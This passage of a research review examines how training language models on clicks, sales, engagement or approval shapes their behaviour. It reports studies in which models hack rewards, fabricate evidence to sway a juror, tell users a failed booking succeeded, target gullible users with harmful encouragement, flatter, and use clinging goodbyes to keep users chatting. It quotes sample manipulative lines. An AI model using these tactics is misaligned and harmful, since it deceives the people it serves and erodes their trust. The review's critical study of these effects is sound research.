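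During a call, a classifier also identifies what the customer is doing, for example objecting or asking how an offer works. The system then finds a matching template in a library of scripts that Zhang and colleagues distilled from successful conversations, and adds it to the model's instructions for that turn. Part of the selling skill is therefore stored outside the model, in text that a person could read.

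GPT-4 judged the results on a ten-point scale. The average score for handling objections rose from 4.77 for the untrained model to 6.00 for the full system. The full system scored only 4.65 for factual correctness on the same task, almost the same as a model trained by imitation alone. The extra training and scripts improved objection handling more than accuracy. The comparison involved no real customers, so it doesn't show whether anyone would buy more.

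*PersuaRL* (Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sells motor insurance using four specialised models, called experts. One chooses one of six persuasion strategies, one classifies what the customer wants, one identifies important terms such as "depreciation", and one labels the customer's mood as positive, neutral or negative. At each turn, a selector chooses which experts to use, and another model writes a reply based on their output.

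Reinforcement learning trains the selector. It tries eight combinations of experts on the same point in a conversation, the writer produces a reply from each, and a reward ranks the eight replies. The reward has five parts:

- fit with the persuasion strategy
- fit with the customer's intent
- relevance to the conversation
- avoidance of repetition
- a language model's verdict on qualities such as persuasiveness and negotiating skill

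Kirti and colleagues then train the writer on the best combination and repeat the process, so that the selector and the writer adapt to each other. None of the five parts is devoted to factual accuracy.

During training, the conversation always continues as it did in the original dialogue, whatever the system replied, so the selector never learns that a question asked now might make a sale easier three turns later. It learns to choose a good next reply, and any longer plan has to come from the example dialogues. GPT-4o drafted most of these dialogues. People wrote the first 50 and checked the rest.

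### Evidence from real customers

*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides the best field evidence on conversational selling. It reports an experiment on a large international shopping platform with 44,614 shoppers who asked for help before buying in September and October 2023. The platform randomly assigned some of them to an AI chatbot, while the rest got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. Sales were 16.3% higher in the chatbot group. Across the platform's AI experiments, neither return rates nor customer ratings got worse.

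The comparison with no service may overstate the effect of persuasion, because many of these shoppers had a question and a plain factual answer might have produced much of the gain. The platform did not share the conversations, and Fang and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of informing people from that of persuading them. Return rates held steady, which is consistent with most buyers getting something they wanted. The study is only partly independent, since one of its five authors worked for the platform and two others consulted for it.

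The platform's other experiments suggest that a fluent general model does not sell well everywhere. Results were weakest in advertising, where Fang and colleagues report no detectable effect on sales. One of the advertising tools rewrote product titles for Google, using a model with no special training for advertisements. Less experienced shoppers responded more strongly to the platform's AI tools in general, perhaps because they needed more help or were easier to influence.

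*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) makes stronger claims, based on a newer and much larger trial of Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that sells Javo, and the paper reports no outside statistical review or study registration.

Javo first learned to imitate the seller's side of whole conversations. It then learned from 190,000 pairs of replies, taken from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, one reply came before progress, such as a booking, and the other came before the customer stalled or left. This method resembles AdLlama's, but uses what the customer did next instead of clicks. Further examples taught Javo limits on what it could claim or offer.

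In a trial on 100 websites from May to September 2026, Tannenbaum compared Javo with a GPT-5.2 agent that had the same tools and interface. Among visitors who chatted, 21.6% more bought something or took another step the site wanted with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent. Javo asked about needs before its first recommendation in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2, and proposed a concrete next step in 88%, compared with 68%. It converted visitors at about the same rate as the websites' human staff.

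Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent, and 16.9% higher than with the GPT-5.2 agent. Revenue with the GPT-5.2 agent was therefore apparently about 6% lower than with no agent (1.100 / 1.169 ≈ 0.94). The GPT-5.2 agent may have distracted people who would otherwise have bought, and chance may account for part of the gap, but Tannenbaum offers no explanation.

The 16.9% difference in revenue is also far above the 1% to 4% that Tannenbaum had expected. Only about 8% of visitors chatted. If their conversions rose by 21.6% and order sizes stayed the same, those visitors would have to account for almost four-fifths of all revenue to produce that difference. The trial is weak evidence for how much sales training adds until someone outside the company repeats it.

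### What the training leaves behind

Training a commercial persuader produces at least four things that someone could reuse separately.

The first is the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights file can copy it, run it with new instructions or train it further. The copy's abilities depend on how the model was trained. AdLlama learned only to rewrite short advertisements, while a model like Javo can hold a whole conversation.

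A reward model can also be used without the language model it helped to train. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a ranking model, trained on past marketing tests, that guides a separate text generator as it writes. A new test on real customers then selects the winner. Somebody could pair a company's reward model with almost any capable language model in the same way. The reward model's scores would still reflect what made people respond to marketing, so they might be wrong for a message on another subject.

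Outcome data record which words worked on whom. They include Meta's 7 million pairs and the 17.4% of Javo's training conversations with a known result. A new owner could use such data to train a larger model or to reward a different goal. AI-Salesman's script library condenses the same kind of information and can be used without training. The method is public, and Jiang and colleagues suggest using it to rewrite material for vaccination or energy-saving campaigns. Such a campaign would need to collect responses to its own messages, since clicks on shop advertisements reveal little about who will get vaccinated.

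Selling produces customer profiles as a by-product. A shopper who answers an agent's questions may reveal a budget, a planned move or a worry about money, and a system like PersuaRL also labels the customer's mood during the conversation. Like the consumer records that SCL bought, such a profile does not persuade anyone by itself, but it can help a persuader choose which worry to mention.

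## How companion and chat products are trained to keep people engaged

Companion apps such as Replika, Character.AI and Chai let people talk to an AI friend, partner or fictional character. They earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, so they depend on people coming back, and a user is usually worth more to them the longer that user stays.

A user's attachment has a value to companion products that it rarely has in a single sale. A user who feels close to a companion returns to it and confides in it, and the model can use those confidences to make its next reply more welcome. They may include whom the user misses and what they are ashamed of, which is more personal than the budget a sales agent might learn. Developers build this commercial interest into training by rewarding engagement, which they infer from behaviour, and approval, which users express with a thumbs-up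 or a star rating.

### Chai's reward for longer conversations

Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, published an early account of such training. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then built a reward model from users' past conversations, using the users' behaviour to label the replies. The simplest rule labelled every reply engaging except the last one before the user left. A stricter rule counted a reply as engaging only if the user sent at least two more messages. They also tried using whether the user pressed the button that asks for a different reply and how many stars the user gave.

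When a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app showed the one that the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's own weights stayed the same at this stage, so whatever the system gained in holding people's attention was in the reward model. In a thirty-day test on new users, Irvine and colleagues compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
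|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether people would keep talking produced the longest conversations, but predicting whether they would accept a reply brought more people back. The return figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points each way, so the order of the lower two rows is uncertain. Still, conversation length looks like an imperfect guide to whether people will return, and people may stay on a companion app partly because they like its replies.

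The reward model also lengthened conversations on a chatbot that another group had fine-tuned, by about as much as on Chai's own. Like an advertiser's reward model, it could therefore be reused with a language model other than the one it was built for.

CHAI still declares engagement as an aim. The *Applied Research* page on its website lists monetisation and engagement as metrics that rise only when the AI gets better. The company now also advertises its safety work. In July 2026, while Apple was reviewing the app, CHAI (2026) announced that its founder, William Beauchamp, believed the latest version was its safest yet. Another company press release describes using suicide-prevention data in training so that the chatbot flags high-risk behaviour.

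### Meta's characters

Meta has since described a much larger effort, covering the AI characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives its goal as improving engagement and reports 15 successive versions of the model. For each version, paid annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. Meta trained a reward model on these choices, using the same Bradley-Terry rule as for AdLlama, and used its output as the main score for reinforcement learning.

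Two further models predicted whether real users would send another message within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Meta used them only to select training examples, because users' behaviour was a noisy signal.

Meta then tested each new version against the old one for seven days on randomly chosen users. It measured breadth, roughly the share of days on which people used the characters, and depth, how much those who used them did so. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

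Version 12 was the exception. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model trained on users' conversations rated its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, a win rate well above the usual range. Its replies also contained many more emojis. This was reward hacking again, and Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

Over the whole series, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became less common. Nie and colleagues count both changes as improvements in quality, and many users would agree, but a model learning to please people would change in the same way. The response measures that Nie and colleagues list include reply length and needless refusals, but none covers loneliness or dependence.

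Chai and Meta trained their models on short stretches of conversation rather than whole relationships. Chai's labels covered the next message or two, Meta's covered the next ten minutes, and Meta's reinforcement learning improved one reply at a time. Longer-term loyalty mattered later, when the companies compared versions of their models on live users. A version that made people attached could win that comparison even if training had never explicitly rewarded attachment.

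### What companion apps do when a user says goodbye

Goodbyes are a good place to look for the effects of training for engagement, because the user wants to leave and the company wants them to stay. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. They did in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old chatbot, and 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. Goodbyes were more common after long conversations.

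The researchers then tested six popular apps: PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.AI, Chai and Flourish. GPT-4o played the users, although the paper's abstract describes the 1,200 farewells as real. In each conversation, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. The researchers recorded 200 replies to these goodbyes for each app. Two people sorted the replies by hand and agreed almost perfectly.

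Of 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 374 used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is run by a public benefit corporation and used none of the tactics.

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye, received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit, and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table combines the two studies. The shares total more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

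| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 0.98 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 19.8% | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 3.60 |
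| Restraint | Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 13.4% | 1.59 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carrying on as if nothing had happened | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Neutral farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a neutral farewell did. The paper's headline figure, a fourteenfold increase in engagement, is so large partly because almost nobody stayed after a neutral farewell. The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds.

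Hinting at something unsaid kept people in the conversation largely by making them curious. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger explained some of the extra messages under every tactic, but people seldom expressed it. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative message, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, but only about 15% reacted negatively and more than two-fifths were polite. A further experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it does not require an established bond.

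In the final experiment, De Freitas and colleagues tested how the tactics might harm a company. They showed 1,137 people a single goodbye message and a fictional app's reply, and asked how they would react, on scales from 0 to 100. The intention to stop using the app averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after a plea not to leave and 74 after physical restraint. Those two tactics also made people more inclined to warn others and more willing to see the company sued. After the hint, intention to quit was 43, about the same as after the neutral reply, and none of the other risks to the company rose either. People recognised the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't seem to mind much. A company that watched only its usage figures and complaints would have little reason to drop it.

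The researchers preregistered the experiments, fixing their analysis in advance, and the effects on behaviour are large. But the participants were paid and had no prior relationship with the companion, and the downsides were measured as stated intentions, not actual cancelled subscriptions. The audit's most common category is also its mildest, since a human host might well ask a guest "You're leaving already?" Without that category, the rate would still be at least 246 in 1,000.

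### Did engagement training cause it?

The audit shows how the products behaved, but De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from training, the developers' instructions or something else.

Chai's 2023 labels suggest how training could teach a chatbot to hold on to users who are trying to leave. If a user says goodbye, the chatbot answers "take care" and the user sends nothing more, that answer is labeled a failure. A reply that provokes two more messages is labeled a success, even if both messages repeat that the user is going. A reward model trained on these labels would probably learn to score clingy replies higher than graceful goodbyes.

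However, of the five apps that gave manipulative replies, Chai gave them least often, even though its engagement training is the best documented. The company may have changed its methods by 2025, but the result is hard to explain by engagement training alone. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some may have been written as jealous lovers. A model could also imitate the many reluctant partings in novels and films. Flourish gave no manipulative replies, but it differs from the other apps in purpose as well as business model, so its result doesn't show that the business model is the cause.

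A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same data, adding an engagement reward for only one. Researchers would give both copies the same characters and instructions, send them the same goodbyes and count the clinging replies. If these became more common only in the copy with the engagement reward, that reward would be the cause. A company could also quickly check whether its reward model scores "please don't leave" above "take care". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, as of 2026, researchers still don't know the basic trade-offs of training a model's character, and cites companies' pursuit of engagement as a reason to study them.

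### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested training a model for user approval, though only with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies, and those ratings served as the reward in repeated rounds of training.

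The model had behaved almost entirely well before this training. Within a few rounds it was doing whatever the ratings favoured:

- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded.
- Asked for advice about something harmful, it left out the risks.
- On politics, it agreed with extreme opinions.

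In these runs every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy conversations with only 2% of users susceptible. A short background to each conversation described the susceptible users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and gave the others sound advice. It did so even in a version where the background did not call anyone gullible.

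A model can gain approval by treating even such a small group differently. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of sober advice and the other two only of encouragement. A model that gives everyone sober advice gets 98 thumbs-ups, and one that encourages everyone gets two. A model that can tell the users apart and respond accordingly gets all 100. The gain from singling out the two is small, but the reward includes no penalty for it.

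Knowing the user becomes dangerous when the user's reactions train the model. After months of private conversations, a companion model has plenty of clues about what each user will reward. Paid annotators are usually anonymous to the model, so it can learn from them only tricks that work on annotators in general.

Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the model from lying in the booking task, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead, asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the change, and did not detect it at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

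The experiment shows that rewarding a model for approval can produce targeted manipulation. It doesn't show how often real users would reward manipulation, because the approval came from a language model following instructions. The trained models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters.

### The GPT-4o update

A few months later, OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). "Sycophancy" is the field's term for telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about a day.

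The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user could make the flattery worse in some cases. In an earlier statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI called its account an early assessment, and because several things changed at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the blog post *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

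OpenAI's update did well in automatic evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it followed the users' judgment and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good.

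Users' approval is a weak safeguard here partly because flattery is easy to miss. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed 34 people pairs of replies, one neutral and one manipulative. Participants readily spotted sexual role-play or a false claim to authority, but they often mistook flattery for ordinary chatbot politeness. A minority preferred some of the manipulative replies because they found them comforting or entertaining. If many testers are like them, a flattering model will be rated higher.

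### Loneliness and dependence

Keeping people engaged with companions is less of a concern if the time does them good, as it apparently does for some. Companions are available at any hour for little or no money, and users needn't worry about annoying them, as *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out. In research reviewed by *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), some users credit them with easing loneliness and even suicidal thoughts. Teenagers can use them to rehearse difficult conversations. De Freitas, who led the farewell study, had earlier found that companions reduce loneliness, largely because users feel heard.

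Results for AI companions are less favourable in longer studies. *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), a summary on an app maker's website, describes short experiments in which a companion eased loneliness about as much as talking to a person. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a three-week trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games. On average, Replika made no significant difference to their social health or relationships.

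Studies that follow users for a year report worse outcomes. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 active Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. The researchers adjusted for dropout, but almost two-thirds of the users were missing from the second survey, so the result depends heavily on that adjustment. They also didn't assign anyone to use a companion, so a third factor, such as a friend moving away, could have both increased use and lowered well-being. In the 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults that Moen describes, the influence ran both ways: heavier use predicted more loneliness, and lonelier people turned to chatbots more.

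In a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper that attracted attention in August 2026, users who confided most in their AI companions had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. This could mean that confiding in a machine backfires, as SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026) concludes, or equally that unhappy people have more to confide.

Harm and benefit can also occur together, as in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026). Heavy use is not necessarily addiction. A review of 12 studies found meaningful bonds but no proof of true psychological attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction, according to *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026).

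Most of this research compares using a companion with not using one, or heavy use with light use. Comparing companions that behave differently is more useful for understanding engagement training. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, cites findings by Kirk and colleagues that people feel more distress at separation from an AI that seeks a relationship with them. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) cites a long-running experiment in which a flattering AI left people less satisfied with their real social lives and less likely to ask friends and family for advice. These results suggest that how a companion behaves matters, as well as how many hours people spend with it.

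In interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that claimed to need them and pressed them to engage more. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. When another participant's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion suggested that they might not understand how much it meant to her. The benefits that users praise, such as patience, constant availability and the feeling of being heard, do not require these behaviors.

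## Why rewarding persuasion alone teaches deception

A reward based only on clicks, sales or further messages is an outcome-only reward, which measures a result and ignores how the model got it. To see how such a reward can teach a model to deceive, Wei and colleagues trained models to win criminal trials.

### A reward for changing a juror's mind

In the experiment, one language model plays a prosecutor and another plays a juror. The prosecutor receives a numbered list of evidence from a real trial at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and has three turns to argue for a conviction. After each turn, the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty, from 0 to 1. The score for the whole game is

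reward = final belief − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score is a small bonus for putting the reasoning and the argument in the required layout. The rest of the reward depends on how far the juror's position shifted.

Suppose the juror starts at 0.1, and leave the format bonus aside. An honest case built on the listed evidence brings the juror to 0.6 and earns a reward of 0.5. Another version adds an invented confession, brings the juror to 0.9 and earns 0.8. The training algorithm has the model argue each case several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If these were the only two attempts, the average would be 0.65. The fabricated case is 0.15 above that and the honest case is 0.15 below, so training makes arguments like the fabricated one more common and arguments like the honest one rarer, even though the honest case moved the juror a long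 way.

Developers can also build this kind of reward from conversations about current issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a reward model trained on 56,283 political conversations to predict how much each turn will change a person's belief.

The courtroom makes fabrications easy to identify because a checker only has to look for each claim in the evidence list. In an open debate, it would need to know whether the claim is true. Wei and colleagues used 1,121 trials from 1674 to 1913 for training and another 100 for testing. The prosecutors were small Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and a larger Qwen model played the juror. The juror was either neutral, starting at 0.5, or stubborn, starting at 0.1. The prosecutor's instructions included a request to be honest.

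Training made both models far more persuasive. With the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The largest possible shift was 0.9, so the trained models left the juror almost certain of guilt. Over the same 100 training steps, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The models also distorted real evidence more often and told the juror what probability to settle on. They fabricated more even in two settings they had not trained on.

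Training against stubborn listeners made the problem worse. The smaller model fabricated something in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against a stubborn one.

A published transcript suggests why rewarding persuasion alone teaches deception. Two men are accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. The trained model opens with mostly real evidence, including a constable's discovery of the clothes under a bed, and the juror moves from 0.1 to 0.45. The juror then says it has seen no confession and no eyewitness. In its next turn, the model cites a handwritten confession and a pub surveillance video timed at 8:17 p.m., even though the trial took place no later than 1913. The real evidence was limited, and the juror had told the model exactly what was missing. Similarly, a customer who says they would buy a tent if it were waterproof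 tells a sales model which false claim could win the sale.

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 games against the stubborn juror, adjusting for the strength of each case and for differences between models and instructions. Fabrication, misrepresentation and dictating the juror's belief were among the tactics most strongly associated with a high final belief, but logical appeal, an honest tactic, was also associated with success. These correlations don't prove that any tactic changed the juror's belief, but they do suggest that the reward doesn't depend on honesty. If so, training can reinforce whichever effective tactic the model finds most easily, and inventing a witness is probably easier than building a better argument from the same twelve facts.

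The study's count of bad tactics may be too low. Its list of 31 acceptable tactics includes time pressure, scarcity and anchoring (using the first piece of information as a reference point for what follows). El-Sayed and colleagues would count some uses of these as manipulation because they exploit mental shortcuts.

### Lies and unrecognised errors

A prosecutor who invents a confession is lying, but a model may not realise it has invented anything. Wei and colleagues classify a fabrication as deception if the model recognises that the evidence doesn't support it, and as hallucination if the model mistakes it for part of the record.

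To tell them apart, the researchers collected 100 fabricated claims from each of three stages: before training, halfway through and at the end. They then asked the model at each stage whether each claim was a true fact about the case. One claim came from the trial of Francis Smith, who killed a man in Hammersmith in 1804, when rumours of a ghost were alarming the neighbourhood. The model had claimed that nobody reported seeing a phantom that night, which the evidence list did not establish. The researchers asked some questions outside the game and others during the trial, just before the point where the model had made the claim.

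The models rejected some of the claims and accepted others, so both explanations seem to apply. Fabrications from late in training were easier to spot, presumably because they were more blatant. But given the same claims, a model that had trained longer mistook more of them for real evidence. The models also made more mistakes during a trial than outside it.

Training therefore produced bolder fabrications while weakening the models' ability to recognise them. One possible reason is that the reward did not depend on telling real evidence from invented evidence. A model that rejects a claim when tested may not have judged it false while writing it. Whether it did hardly matters to the juror, but a developer who asks a model whether its claims are true will miss some of the false ones.

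### Competing for customers, voters and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied outcome-only training in settings closer to commerce. Two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay faithful to the source material. Each model wrote two versions of a message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred.

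The researchers tried two training methods. In the first, the model learned to imitate the winning messages. In the second, it also learned to predict the audience's comments on both versions. The table gives the result of every run. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained self, minus 50 percentage points. The last column gives the share of messages in which another model, GPT-4o, found a problem.

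| Task | Model | Training | Gain | Problems before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | Winners | 0.08 | Misrepresentation 0.91% → 1.43% |
| Sales | Qwen | Winners and comments | 0.52 | Misrepresentation 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | Winners | 6.26 | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.41% |
| Sales | Llama | Winners and comments | 5.93 | Misrepresentation 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | Winners | 2.41 | Disinformation 5.70% → 6.97%; populism 26.69% → 30.01% |
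| Elections | Qwen | Winners and comments | 3.04 | Disinformation 5.70% → 7.23%; populism 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | Winners | 4.16 | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41%; populism 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections | Llama | Winners and comments | 4.87 | Disinformation 5.08% → 6.41%; populism 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media | Qwen | Winners | 5.44 | Disinformation 1.66% → 3.97%; unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.69% |
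| Social media | Qwen | Winners and comments | 7.51 | Disinformation 1.66% → 4.79%; unsafe encouragement 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | Winners | 2.82 | Disinformation 7.78% → 6.64%; unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media | Llama | Winners and comments | 2.43 | Disinformation 7.78% → 5.53%; unsafe encouragement 0.98% → 1.37% |

The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it is by combining figures from different runs. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from two different runs of Llama. The run with the larger gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's 4.9% gain with Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation and 12.5% rise in populism. Qwen's gain in that run was about half of Llama's. Only the social media figures all come from a single run. The "sales" are also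 simulated shoppers' choices.

Some of the absolute rates are small. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation was from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked the untrained model's pitches three times and flagged 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54% of them, so the flagged share varied between checks by more than Llama's increase. Qwen's pitches became more deceptive with almost no gain in sales. Taken alone, the sales results are weak evidence that competition leads to deception.

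The evidence from Qwen's social media posts is stronger. Disinformation nearly tripled in the run with the largest gain in the table, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. "Disinformation" means any number or statistic that is missing from the source. In one post, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article reported at least 78. The measure counts minor errors as well as serious fabrications, and it misses false claims that contain no numbers. The populism check flags phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people", which can inflame an audience without deceiving it.

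Llama's social media posts are the exception, as disinformation fell under both training methods while the posts became more popular. Llama had started with a much higher rate of disinformation than Qwen, and perhaps this audience didn't like its invented numbers. Whether an outcome-only reward encourages or discourages a falsehood can depend on whether the falsehood helps.

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. Thirty-eight participants compared pitches for 49 products that the model wrote before and after training on winners and comments. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated shoppers. So the gain in persuasiveness carried over to people. But the test covered only sales and did not examine whether false claims caused the preference. At a misrepresentation rate of 2.60%, only one or two of the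 49 trained pitches would misrepresent the product, so most of the gain probably came from something else.

### Pressure without retraining

Commercial pressure can also encourage manipulation without any change to a model's weights. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a simple form of artificial evolution to improve AI buyers that haggled with AI sellers over used cars, furniture and other goods. The program instructed each buyer to express a sequence of emotions, such as sadness or anger. It kept the sequences that saved the most money in the fewest rounds, recombined them and added random changes. A failed negotiation scored zero, and honesty did not affect the score. The evolved buyers saved more than buyers with one fixed emotion or no emotional instructions.

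In a transcript from the simulations, a buyer with a target price of $108 for a chandelier offers $60, sighing that this is all it can afford. It later talks of skipping meals to pay $85. Another buyer claims that medical bills have left it only $2,000 for a car, then agrees to pay $2,500. Long and colleagues attribute the manipulation they found to the sellers, although only the buyers' emotions evolved. They also give examples but no counts, so the study doesn't show that the evolutionary process made lying more common.

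*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) provides firmer evidence from five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which the researchers did not train further. In each simulated market, ten sellers offered real software tools for collecting data from Amazon or Instagram, and AI buyers chose a tool from its description alone. Each seller could see a sample of its own tool's output, its rivals' descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool. Its only instruction was to get its tool selected more often in the next round.

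Sellers running on all five models came to promise more data in their tool descriptions, and the tools usually failed to return it. With four of the models, sellers exaggerated mildly and buyers succeeded about as often as before. Sellers running on Gemini 3.8 Flash promised much more and copied the most popular descriptions until the tools were hard to tell apart. On Amazon, the buyers' success rate then fell from 89% to about 30%, barely better than the 28% expected from random choice.

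The incentive was the same in every market, but the amount of deception depended heavily on the model, and it also depended on the instructions. In a shorter repeat of the Amazon market, adding one sentence that asked sellers to claim only what their tools returned made the exaggeration under Gemini mild. Telling sellers that revenue depended entirely on being selected made it worse.

### Would real audiences reward the same lies?

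Most of this evidence comes from simulated listeners, who may be easier to deceive than people. The juror in the Old Bailey experiment is told that the prosecutor may hold evidence back, but that whatever the prosecutor reveals "is always true". This instruction and the lack of a defence lawyer to object help explain how a surveillance video could pass as evidence in a trial from 1913 or earlier. A real shopper can read reviews, look up the product and return it, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users might therefore punish fabrications.

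Simulated listeners also differ from people in what persuades them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) compared eight models with users of ChangeMyView, a forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The models judged whether each reply would succeed. Their agreement with the users ranged from 0.079 to 0.178, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini, which played every customer, voter and social media user in *Moloch's Bargain*, scored lowest.

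Some models accepted too many replies and others rejected too many, so a simulation could understate the problem as well as exaggerate it. Chen and colleagues also found that models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and less to emotional appeals. A model trained on real people's reactions might therefore invent fewer experts and documents and use fear or pity more.

The results also depend on the make-up of the audience. The simulated people in *Moloch's Bargain* had short biographies, including one for Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou replaced these with basic facts such as age, education and income, misrepresentation and populism still rose. Averaged over the four runs for each task, election disinformation did not change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%.

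The use of AI judges is a smaller worry. In a check by Wei and colleagues, human reviewers agreed with 95% of a judge's verdicts on 30 games. That figure may be too high, because the reviewers could see the judge's answers. None of the games came from models trained on the outcome-only reward, although the main result depends on those models. However, the judge had instructions not to count doubtful cases as fabrications, and the published examples are blatant. The findings on tool descriptions depend even less on a model's opinion. A judge listed the data each tool should return according to its description, and Tang and colleagues checked that list against what the tools returned.

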